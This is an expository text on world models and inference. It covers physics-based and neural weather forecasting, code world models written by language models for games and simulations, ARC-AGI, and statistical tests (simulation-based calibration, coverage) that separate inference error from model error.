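### How a computer forecasts the weather

So far the simulator has taken little compute to run. In weather forecasting, running the model forward is also a large computation, and the program only approximates the equations it is supposed to solve.

Weather forecasters must first infer the current state of the atmosphere, because nobody can measure the temperature, wind and humidity everywhere. A program estimates that state by combining millions of observations with a recent forecast. Meteorologists call the result an analysis and use it as the starting point for the next forecast.

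The equations for the movement, heat and moisture of air are well established, but nobody can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere. A program therefore divides the air into boxes and calculates how each one changes over short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses boxes 9 km wide in its physics-based ensemble, according to its *Newsletter #184*. Halving the width takes roughly eight times the computation, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be half as long.

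A thundercloud can be narrower than a box, so the program cannot simulate the cloud's air currents. Instead, it estimates the cloud's rain from the average temperature and humidity of the box, using a rule of thumb called a parametrization. Scientists tune these rules to typical weather, and they may work less well in extreme conditions. The resulting mistakes are inference error if we treat the equations as the world model, and model error if we treat the program as the world model.

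The atmosphere is also chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs predict different weather. Forecasters therefore run the program about 50 times from slightly different starting states, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs predict frost in Vienna on Friday, the estimated probability of frost is 20%. The ensemble covers uncertainty about the starting state better than it covers mistakes in the program, because every run uses the same grid and mostly the same rules.

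Better observations, programs and computers have extended useful weather forecasts by about a day per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

### Networks that forecast without the equations

Since 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have produced forecasts as good as these or better. Most learn from ERA5, an ECMWF reconstruction that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. The networks are therefore partly emulators, fast models that reproduce a simulator's output, but they also learn from the observations that corrected the simulator.

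GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. According to Messori and colleagues, it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. DeepMind's later GenCast produces an ensemble of possible futures, and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 such combinations. Networks like these can make a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the physics-based system needs a supercomputer.

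NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air movements on a coarse grid and uses a neural network in place of the rules of thumb. The developers trained the network while it was connected to the solver, so it learned corrections that improve the whole forecast. They reported that its ensemble forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to 15 days, but the model did not extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

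ECMWF now runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. A single-forecast version entered operation in February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble in July 2025, with grid boxes 31 km wide. ECMWF upgraded both versions, together with IFS, on 12 May 2026. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS typically has errors 5–15% smaller than those of IFS in the medium range. Its rain forecasts are about as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but tends to make them too weak. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* shows that the learned ensemble predicts temperatures high in the atmosphere less accurately than the physics-based one.

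AIFS replaces only the forward part of the computation. It still starts from the physics-based system's analysis, and it was trained on earlier analyses that had their own particular errors. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested an improved analysis with the older AIFS, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training on the new analysis removed almost all of this increase. Improving one component of such a system can therefore make its predictions worse.

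### Weather that nobody has seen before

Forecasting record-breaking weather is a good test of whether a fast neural network that replaces a weather simulator has learned something general. The network learns only from past weather, whereas the simulator's equations of motion still apply when temperatures exceed the record.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other networks against ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The networks predicted too few records of heat, cold and wind. They also underestimated how far the weather would exceed the old record, and their errors grew with that margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had limited ability to extrapolate.

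Developers trained each of these networks to give a single forecast that minimizes average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so even a perfect network of this type would never predict a record in this situation. A single physics-based run would predict 42°C half the time, and would give a false alarm in half the cases where the temperature turned out to be 36°C. Evaluating forecasts only on days when the record was broken leaves out those false alarms.

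*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural networks that produce ensembles, a model of the GenCast type and its successor WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the average squared error in the probability of a heat record was 21% lower than ECMWF's for the GenCast-type model and 24% lower for WeatherNext 2. Between 39% and 45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

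Part of the gap exists because raw physics-based ensembles have too little spread. A standard statistical correction cut ECMWF's missed records to 9–16%, about the same as the networks'. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and their probabilities were still less accurate than the networks'.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also studied 2022, using four learned ensembles and records of cold and wind as well as heat. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time. As the weather went further beyond the record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. The rankings of single-forecast models could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather the researchers treated as the truth.

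*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the single-forecast models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and that their rankings differed between scores mostly because each score penalizes different kinds of miscalibration. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and still judge physics-based models better at predicting records, but their formal review left out preprints. The newer results are strong evidence that learned ensembles can predict heat beyond local records. But they cover one year, and a record in one place may resemble past weather somewhere else, so they are weaker evidence about how the ensembles would perform in a climate that is unfamiliar everywhere.

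### What people can check in each kind of forecast

| System | Large-scale movement of air | Smaller processes | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, such as IFS | Known equations on a grid | Rules of thumb from scientists | Every equation and rule, each of which they can change or switch off |
| Hybrid, such as NeuralGCM | Known equations on a coarse grid | Neural network | The equations, and what the network adds in each box |
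| Learned, such as GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS | Neural network | The same network | Inputs and outputs |

Even the physics-based program is epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nobody can follow all its steps. But if it makes cyclones too strong, a scientist can change its rule for friction over the sea and run it again, whereas AIFS has no equivalent rule to change.

The inputs and outputs of a learned model are still ordinary physical quantities, so scientists can test, for example, whether its wind and pressure fields are physically consistent with each other. Some learned forecasts fail such tests, including one of a European windstorm that Messori and colleagues describe. Developers can also impose limits, such as forbidding negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that physical constraints substantially improved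 the model's rain forecasts.

Accuracy scores alone can miss these problems. Clare and colleagues report that the second version of AIFS correctly reproduces the Hadley circulation, the large loop of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The previous version got this circulation wrong, but correcting it did not directly improve the scores.

### Changing the theory

In 1929, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws underlying all of chemistry and much of physics, but that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve. He called for practical approximations. An exact quantum description of n particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2^n numbers, so describing 300 particles takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

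Chemists often avoid the calculation by using a coarser theory. A student can quickly estimate the heat from burning methane by looking up the average energies of four kinds of chemical bond, adding those for the bonds that form and subtracting those for the bonds that break. This gives 808 kilojoules per mole, compared with a measured value of about 802. The method is less accurate for molecules such as benzene, in which some of the electrons that hold the molecule together do not belong to any one bond. Its error for benzene is roughly 150 kilojoules per mole.

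LeCun and Manyika discuss the same practice in science generally. LeCun says that the level of abstraction defines a branch of science, and that nobody would use quantum field theory to predict a conversation. He also thinks dropping detail makes longer predictions possible. Unlike an emulator, a coarse theory has its own concepts, such as bonds, cells or species, that people can reason with.

Scientist AI would tend to underestimate how well a theory explains the data if the theory is hard to compute with. A detailed theory may give high probability to only a few configurations of the world, which the inference network can easily miss. Bengio and colleagues think this bias would lead Scientist AI to coarse theories. It would therefore use quantum physics for small molecules, chemistry for larger ones and biology for organisms, trusting each theory only where the network can compute with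 it well.

We can test this argument on the warning-light machine. Suppose a learner estimates likelihoods with the variational method from the previous section, treating the faults as independent. Under the correct model, a light is on with probability 0.137, but the method returns only 0.081 because it leaves out every explanation without fault A. It makes no error when the light is off. Among 1,000 machines, about 137 lights would be on, and the errors multiply, so the method underestimates the likelihood of the full data set by a factor of about 10^31. A crude rival theory, in which 10% of lights go on for no stated reason, fits the data about 1,000 times worse than the correct model. But its likelihood is easy to compute exactly, so the learner would prefer it by a factor of about 10^28.

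The effect that Bengio and colleagues describe is therefore real and can be very strong. But the correct model here is also easy to compute with, since a single product gives the exact likelihood. The learner rejected it because the learner's inference method suited it badly. With limited computation, a learner may select a theory that happens to suit the network, even if that theory is not a good approximation in the way chemistry is.

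Variational methods always underestimate the likelihood, but a network trained to predict it directly might overestimate it for some theories. A learner that compares many theories would tend to pick those whose likelihood the network overestimates most.

The history of science gives the argument only limited support. Chemists had the periodic table and the idea of bonds decades before quantum mechanics, so they did not adopt these ideas to save computation. Scientists who calculate with bond energies still regard quantum mechanics as the more accurate theory. Scientist AI would likewise need to distinguish a theory it doubts from one that takes too much computation to use.

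In weather forecasting, the accurate predictor that needs the least computation is often an unreadable neural network. A preference for less computation could therefore push the world model away from readable laws. Bengio and colleagues also want short theories, but enough data can outweigh that preference. Their design allows such a network to serve as the inference machine while the equations remain the world model. The system would then have to judge the equations by their best available approximation, which might be much slower than the network.

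Bengio and colleagues propose tracking "computational uncertainty", the part of an answer's uncertainty that more computing could remove, and using it to be more cautious about actions that might cause harm. If each theory's likelihood came with the same kind of estimate, people reading the world model could see whether a theory ranked low because it fitted the data badly or because the network could not compute the theory's predictions. That would require the network to detect its own errors, but nothing in the variational learner from the warning-light example indicates that its 0.081 is too low.

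## World models written as programs by language models

Specialists spent years on the models behind NET-VISA and the weather forecasts, but a large language model can write a small world model in minutes from a rulebook and a few records of what happened. The model it writes is an ordinary computer program, which researchers call a code world model. People can read, test and edit the program, and a planner or sampler can run it thousands of times without calling the language model again.

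### From a rulebook to a working program

At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent that learns board and card games this way:

1. The agent plays five games with random moves and records the states, the legal moves, the scores and what each player could see.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads these records and the rules in English, and writes a Python program for the game.
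3. Software turns every recorded step into tests. The program fails if it crashes or if its prediction differs from the record.
4. The language model receives the error message from a failed test and rewrites the program. This continues until every test passes or the agent has used up its budget of language model calls.
5. During play, a tree search runs the program forward 1,000 times before each move.

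In step 4, the agent keeps several versions of the program. It usually revises a version that already passes many tests or one that it has rarely revised, so it doesn't get stuck on a bad early draft.

A toy card game shows what such a program looks like. Two players each get one card from a deck of three: a Jack, a Queen and a King. The first player can fold and lose 1 point, or bet, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 points from the other. The functions below resemble those that *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists as the standard parts of a game program.

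```python
import random

CARDS = [1, 2, 3]                      # Jack, Queen, King

def get_legal_actions(state):
    return [] if "action" in state else ["fold", "bet"]

def apply_action(state, action):
    return {**state, "action": action}

def get_reward(state):                 # points for the first player
    if state["action"] == "fold":
        return -1
    return 2 if state["mine"] > state["theirs"] else -2

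def get_observation(state):            # the first player sees one card
    return state["mine"]

def sample_hidden_state(card_seen):    # guess the other card
    other = random.choice([c for c in CARDS if c != card_seen])
    return {"mine": card_seen, "theirs": other}
```

The first four functions run the game forward. The last one performs inference, because it guesses what the player can't see from what the player sees. A planner holding the Queen would call it many times and get the Jack in about half the guesses and the King in the rest. Betting then scores 0 on average and folding scores −1, so the planner bets.

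Software can test the inference function by passing each guess through get_observation and checking that the result is the card the player saw. But an impossible guess, such as one that gives both players the Queen, can pass this test. In the version that Lehrach and colleagues mainly used, the function instead guesses the whole history of the game, including the deal, and the program replays that history under its own rules. Every guess is then at least a possible state under those rules.

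Even then, the function can make some guesses too often and others too rarely. Suppose it always guesses that the opponent has the King when the player holds the Queen. Every guess is possible and matches the observation, so the function passes. The planner would expect to lose 2 points by betting, so it would fold, even though betting is better on average. Lehrach and colleagues accept this weakness because exact inference can take exponential time. They also assume that the other players choose legal moves at random, so the agent learns nothing about an opponent's hand from a large bet.

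These tests rely on records that reveal the hidden cards after the game. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder setting in which the agent never sees those cards. The only remaining checks are that the program runs and that the guessed histories reproduce what the player saw, so the method relies on the rulebook to keep the language model from inventing meaningless hidden variables. Accuracy fell, but the agent still matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro overall.

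### Planning with a program or choosing moves directly

The main experiment compared two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Pro to play games. In one, the model wrote a program and a tree search chose the moves. In the other, the model read the rules and chose each move itself. Both methods played ten games, including four that the researchers had invented so that no code for them existed online. The program with tree search did at least as well as the model choosing its own moves in nine of the ten.

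Many of these wins were forfeits, because the arena did not show players which moves were legal and a player who tried an illegal move lost. All 200 of the search's wins at backgammon were forfeits, as were 189 of 200 at an invented version of chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited almost every game of gin rummy. The gin rummy program predicted only about three quarters of new steps correctly, even after 500 calls to the language model. Against an opponent with the correct rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games.

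Other results are better evidence of planning. The search won all 200 games of Connect Four, only three of them by forfeit, and 182 of 200 games of an invented, larger version of tic-tac-toe, none by forfeit. Having the rules as a program does help a player avoid illegal moves, but a newer language model would probably break the rules less often, which might greatly shrink the gap in games such as backgammon.

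Lehrach and colleagues also played their agent against the same search using the correct game code. They describe the two as similarly good in every game without hidden information. But in their detailed figures for backgammon, the agent lost more than 90% of the time, even though its program had predicted 99.9% of test steps correctly. High accuracy on recorded steps therefore doesn't ensure good play, a problem that *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines.

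The search can be slow, so the researchers also trained neural networks to choose moves, using millions of steps played inside each program. This is amortized inference, with the program generating the training data. The networks need no search during play, but in the games without hidden information they almost always lost to the search.

### Many small rules instead of one program

Two systems from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, established code world models for deterministic environments with a single agent. WorldCoder learns while it acts. Its language model revises the program whenever a recorded step contradicts it or the planner cannot find a way to reach the goal, according to *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026). GIF-MCTS starts from existing records and uses tree search to guide how the program is written. Both systems try to produce a single program for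 the whole environment, which becomes hard to find and repair as the environment gets more complicated.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead have a language model write hundreds of small programs, each for one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system multiplies their predictions:

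P(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Each p is one rule's probability for the value, and each θ is that rule's weight. Suppose a monster can step left or right, and the only relevant rule gives "left" a probability of 0.8. With a weight of 1, the model's prediction is 0.8. A weight of 2 raises it to 0.94, a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67, and a weight of 0 gives 0.5, as if the rule did not exist. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded steps most probable and deletes rules whose weights are close to zero.

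Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, after a demonstration of less than a minute. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a skull to reach a key. Only PoE-World with a planner got the key. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had not reached it after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, which is played to 21 points, PoE-World lost by about 12 points and WorldCoder lost by 17. PPO eventually won by 17 points, but it needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World.

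PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines of code, and WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. The shorter program let the player fly and fire bullets that the game doesn't have. It was much easier to read but wrong, which is a reason to check how well a theory fits before judging it by its length.

In the same experiment, planning improved with almost no gain in prediction accuracy. PoE-World also learns "hard constraints" that rule out physically impossible scenes. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts with these constraints and in two of nine without them, but the model predicted nearly the same share of next scenes correctly (31% with them and 30% without). Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints make bad predictions just good enough for long plans.

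*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that uses a similar product of rules, called laws. Each law has a precondition, which says when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the things it governs. A law about zombies does not affect steps without a zombie, and its weight changes only on steps where it applies. The system learned the laws of Crafter, a survival game with crafting and combat, from one episode without goals or rewards. In 16 of 23 test scenarios, it was better than a strong earlier method at telling the true next state from implausible ones.

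Both systems read lists of objects rather than images. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt the object detector by hand for each Atari game, so they tested only two.

### Chance, hidden conditions and images

PoE-World and OneLife assume that the features of the next state vary independently once the past is known. This may well be true of a zombie's step and the player's step, but it is not true of a shop's number of customers and its profit that day, because a day with unexpectedly many customers is also likely to be profitable.

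CASSANDRA handles such links by splitting the world model in two. A language model writes code for effects that are certain, such as paying for a new oven, and helps to build a causal graph for the rest. It proposes several graphs from a description of the business. A search then makes random changes to the arrows and looks for a graph with a high score:

score = fit to the data − penalty for extra arrows + plausibility

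The plausibility term is the logarithm of the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the graph agrees with the description. The language model therefore supplies a prior, as an expert might. Neural networks learn the probabilities of each variable given its causes.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues first tested CASSANDRA on a simulated coffee shop over 50 days. A planner using it ended with an average of 9,951 units of money, compared with 4,853 when the model treated the uncertain variables as independent and 1,670 when the graph search started at random, without help from the language model. Yet all versions had about the same average error in predicting the next day. The researchers conclude that average error may not show whether a model has the causes right. The final graph also includes a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, which a reader can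 spot and delete.

In a harder theme-park simulation, 95% of runs with CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% when the model assumed independence. These results are promising, but the simulators suit the method. Several of the CASSANDRA researchers also built the theme-park simulator, and they told the system in advance which variables were random. Planning each action took about an hour of computation.

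In many Atari games, the recorded state omits conditions that affect what happens next, such as the edges of the platforms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single program for such games. The language model writes the program in one pass, using recorded steps in which something unusual happened and a file that describes the controls, objects and wall layout.

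For the actions that the planner chose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio's program predicted the player's exact position eight frames later 48.7% of the time. PoE-World managed 0.3%. But the planner, itself a language model, completed five of eight subgoals with either model, and also five when the real game supplied perfect previews. The planner was therefore probably the limiting factor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, the system completed all eight subgoals whichever model it used. (Dong and colleagues replaced PoE-World's own planner, which was too slow in their setup, so they did not test the complete PoE-World system.)

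Mind-Studio's program is also deterministic, so it cannot represent an enemy that moves at random, and an action that looks safe in the preview can still fail. In 56 pairs of models tested in the same game with the same planner, the model with more accurate predictions did at least as well as the other in 44 pairs, but strictly better in only 16.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by having people write the rules and a neural network learn to recognize the concepts in images. The rules are written in a logic with words for "next" and "eventually". Under one rule, an agent in cell (1,2) that moves right will be in cell (1,3) next, unless there is a wall. The training data record only facts about a whole episode, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, and do not include the location of anything.

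The rules help to fill in the rest. If the agent tried to move right and stayed where it was, there must be a wall to its right. However, the network could also satisfy that rule by predicting that there is no agent anywhere, because the rule would then not apply. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by letting the rule change the network's predictions about the wall but not about the agent. This shortcut is a small example of how readable labels can have the wrong meaning. Here the researchers could compare the labels with the true positions, and the two matched almost perfectly, but that check would not be possible for a cause that nobody can observe.

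Readable rules were a large advantage when the world changed. In one test, a door that used to stay open began to open and close at every step. After the researchers replaced the rules without changing the neural network, the system solved 95% of the tasks. A JEPA model, a learned latent world model of the kind LeCun favours, solved 7% without retraining, but there was no way to give it the new rule. The comparison also depends on people already having complete and correct rules, on nothing being random, and on one image showing everything relevant.

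### A new program for every question

The systems described so far build one model of a game or business and reuse it. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) proposes a design in which a language model writes a small probabilistic program for each question and a general inference algorithm computes the answer.

Suppose someone asks how likely a rowing team is to win tomorrow, given that it lost today after its best rower slept badly. A language model might write a program that gives each rower a hidden strength, lowers it for those who are tired, and lets the faster boat win most of the time. Rejection sampling can then estimate the answer from the runs in which the team lost today. TrueSkill works similarly, but its developers had to choose the variables in advance and did not include sleep.

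This design avoids much of the difficulty of exact inference. A model of everything that could affect a race would have far too many variables to sum over, but a program with ten variables is easy to compute with. However, the language model may leave out a variable that matters, such as the weather. The answer can then be wrong even if the sampler works perfectly, and nothing in the program will reveal the omission. There are also usually no recorded races to test the program on, so numbers such as the effect of bad sleep come from the language model's general knowledge.

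The proposal is mainly a theory of how people think about unfamiliar situations, so the test was whether its answers agreed with people's. On short descriptions of sports events, the system matched human judgments more closely than the same language model did without a program, whether the model answered immediately or reasoned in words first. This is evidence that the programs capture something about human reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the answers are accurate, since people can share mistaken assumptions about sport.

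### How much of each system people can read

Nobody can fully explain why a language model wrote a particular line of code, because the reasons lie in its weights. This matters less when the model writes a program than when it answers directly, because an engineer can check a function without knowing who wrote it and correct one rule without retraining anything. But checks against the records cover only the events in them. The code for other events depends on the rulebook or on what the language model learned from similar games, and someone has to read that code to find a mistake.

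Most of the systems also contain parts that a person can't read, or that mean little on their own:

| System | Readable | Hard or impossible to read |
|---|---|---|
| Lehrach and colleagues' game player | Game rules and guesses about hidden cards, in Python | Thousands of simulated continuations in each search |
| PoE-World and OneLife | Each small rule | The combined effect of many weighted rules |
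| CASSANDRA | Code for certain effects, and the causal graph | Neural networks that supply the probabilities |
| Mind-Studio | One complete program and the file about the game | The language model that chooses the actions |
| Andreoni and colleagues' system | Rules and names of concepts | The neural network that recognizes the concepts |

In Lipton's terms, these models are mostly decomposable but rarely simulatable. For example, a reader of PoE-World's 4,000 lines can judge a rule about skulls in seconds, but to predict the player's next position, they would have to find every rule that applies and multiply the rules' predictions with the right weights.

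### Solving new puzzles without an explicit model

The strongest reason to do without an explicit model is that large neural systems now do very well on tests meant to require one. The ARC-AGI benchmarks measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. In the first two versions, the system gets two to six pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a rule is applied. It has to work out the rule, which is different in every task, and apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

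*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how far a system can get on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. The system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them at random, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to suggest promising changes. It returns its best answer and an approximate probability distribution over answers, and a person can read all of its reasoning.

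AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which they say cost over 5,000 times as much. The scores are not directly comparable, because those entries ran on a private set, while developers can study the public tasks as they build a system. On the contest's leaderboard, a combination of AlexNot and the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53%. Case and Danger take this as a sign that the two approaches work better together, and they do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

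Frontier models score far higher than AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2, though they run in data centres rather than on the contest's limited hardware. They also do well on ARC-AGI-3, but scores there depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so results from different harnesses are not directly comparable. AlexNot has no ARC-AGI-3 score because Case and Danger only sketch a design for those games.

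The success of these models makes it hard to argue that a system needs a separate, readable world model to cope with new rules. A neural network may represent a puzzle's rules in its weights and working text, but it can find the answer without anyone writing those rules as a program. The remaining reasons for an explicit model are that people can inspect it, change it and run it with little compute. These reasons matter little in a puzzle, where an answer key shows whether the output is right, but they matter more when someone has to judge a plan before carrying it out.

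Better language models should also write better world models. Lehrach and colleagues compared using Gemini 2.5 Pro to play games directly with using it to write world models. A newer model might make fewer illegal moves as a player and also write a correct program for gin rummy, but we can't tell from their results which use would improve more.

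## Testing the model and the inference separately

Model error and inference error together limit how far off an answer can be:

|computed − true| ≤ |computed − implied| + |implied − true|

The implied answer is what exact inference would give with the same model, so the first term on the right is the inference error and the second is the model error. For the warning-light machine, the true answer is the share of machines with fault A among real machines whose light is on.

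Suppose this share is 0.59, as the original table implies. The computed answer could be wrong because the table has the wrong prior for A, or because the program's sampler never tries fault C.

| Prior for A in the table | Inference | Computed probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (correct) | Exact | 0.59 |
| 0.10 (correct) | Sampler that never tries C | 0.67 |
| 0.133 (too high) | Exact | 0.67 |
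| 0.075 (too low) | Sampler that never tries C | 0.59 |

A bad sampler and a bad probability table can each produce the same wrong answer, 0.67. In the last row, both are bad and their errors cancel. The low prior alone would lower the answer to 0.51, but the sampler raises it again. Someone who compared only this answer with reality would approve both components, and correcting the table alone would make the answer worse. The errors cancel only for this question, because the sampler still gives fault C a probability of zero instead of 0.13.

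### Testing the inference

The most direct test compares the program's answers with exact ones. That works for three faults, and Quickscore can supply exact answers for QMR-DT patients with few positive findings. But doctors need the approximation for patients with many positive findings, and a program that does well on easy cases may fail on hard ones. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that exact answers exist only for the simplest models, which usually differ in structure from the models people want to use.

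Their method, SBC for short, needs no exact answers because the tester creates cases with a known truth. For the household epidemic, where p is the probability of infecting a housemate, it works like this:

1. Draw a "true" value of p from the prior, say 0.35.
2. Simulate one household with that value.
3. Give the simulated data to the inference program and ask for nine draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine are below 0.35. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank of the truth.
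5. Repeat all of this 1,000 times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the inference is correct, the true value and the nine draws all come from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. Each rank should then occur about 100 times. The shape of an uneven plot suggests what is wrong. If the program's posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the nine draws too often, so ranks 0 and 9 are too common. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and draws that are too low produce too many high ranks.

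The original test missed some errors. For example, a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes, because the truth also comes from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that testers can catch this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood. When the warning light is on, about 84% of draws from the prior contain no fault and so have a likelihood of zero. The truth always has a likelihood above zero, so it would rank too high. They also extended the test to yes-or-no unknowns such as faults, where many draws tie with the truth, by giving the truth a random place among the ties.

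Inference can pass the test for each unknown separately and still get their joint distribution wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a statistical model to decisions by language models. Its uniform ranks in 999 simulations were strong evidence against many coding and sampling errors, but could not rule out errors in how the parameters vary together. For the lit machine, the independent approximation gets the probability of each fault right but gives "no faults" a probability of 0.24. It would pass the test for A, B and C separately but fail a test that ranked the likelihood.

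SBC also averages over everything that is plausible under the prior, whereas a doctor cares about one patient. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for the data at hand. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. The tester draws the "truths" from the program's posterior for the real data and simulates new data from each. The program then repeats the inference with the real and simulated data together, and the tester checks the ranks as before.

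This concentrates the test on relevant cases, but it relies on the posterior it is testing. The sampler that never tries fault C would pass, because none of the simulated truths would include C. Ordinary SBC would detect the error with enough runs, because 2% of its simulated truths include C, so it is better to use both versions.

A failed SBC check does not show where the mistake is. Modrák and colleagues explain that it means only that the simulator, the model code inside the inference program and the algorithm do not all match. Running two algorithms on the same model can narrow the search. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) did this with two samplers, whose results agreed in most cases.

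### Overconfident networks

Expected coverage is a related test that is easier to interpret. For each simulated case, the tester finds the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the program's posterior, and checks whether the true value lies inside. Over n cases,

coverage = (number of regions that contain the truth) / n

Coverage should be about 0.90. If it is lower, the program is overconfident, and if it is higher, the program is too cautious. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues argue in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021) that scientists should prefer caution, because a region that is too small can exclude the true value and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values.

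One study measured coverage for neural networks and for approximate Bayesian computation on seven problems, including an epidemic on a grid, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves from black holes. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was worse with fewer simulations, but even the largest number tried, about 131,000, did not guarantee enough coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though sometimes not enough.

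Amortized networks were much easier to test because one trained network can approximate the posteriors for thousands of simulated cases. Methods that approximate a single posterior had to start again for each of 300 cases, which took about 2,800 days of processor time for the common problems, compared with 200 for an amortized method. Even then, the result describes the training procedure in general, not the posterior that a scientist uses.

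*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later remedies. One, called balancing, adds a term to the training objective that favours cautious answers. The trained networks were usually close to calibrated or too cautious, but balancing needs many simulations.

The other remedy works with fewer simulations. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, rather than a single set, and averages the answers of 100 networks drawn from it. Delaunoy designed the starting distribution so that, before training, this average roughly equals the simulator's prior. The prior is calibrated but contains no information from the data, and training then moves the average towards the posterior. On four test problems, the networks were cautious or only slightly overconfident even with about ten simulations. In the most cautious setting, they could need a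 few orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to become equally informative. Hermans and colleagues had already noted that a program can get perfect coverage by returning the prior, so a coverage score means little without a measure of how much the program learned from the data.

### Testing the model

All of these inference tests use data simulated from the model. Suppose that 5% of real machines have a loose wire that turns on the light, and that the table does not include this fault. Then only 46% of real machines with the light on have fault A. Exact inference with the table still gives fault A a probability of 0.59, and it would pass every test above because the simulated machines have no loose wires. Talts et al., Modrák et al., and Hermans et al. all warn about this limit.

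Talts and colleagues recommend posterior predictive checks for the model. The tester fits the model to real data, simulates new data from the fitted model and looks for differences between the two. The table predicts about 137 lit lights among 1,000 machines, with a standard deviation of 11. With the loose wires, about 180 lights are on, which is far too many to be due to chance.

But the technician might respond by adjusting the model until it fits. Raising the prior of A from 0.10 to about 0.157 makes the model predict 180 lights, so the check passes. This change also raises the probability of A given a lit light to 0.71, even further from the correct 0.46.

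Formal tests for a wrong model can miss this too. Statisticians call a simulator misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of real data. If the data consist only of lights and the prior of A is adjustable, the model without the wire is not misspecified in this sense, because setting the prior to 0.157 reproduces the distribution of the lights.

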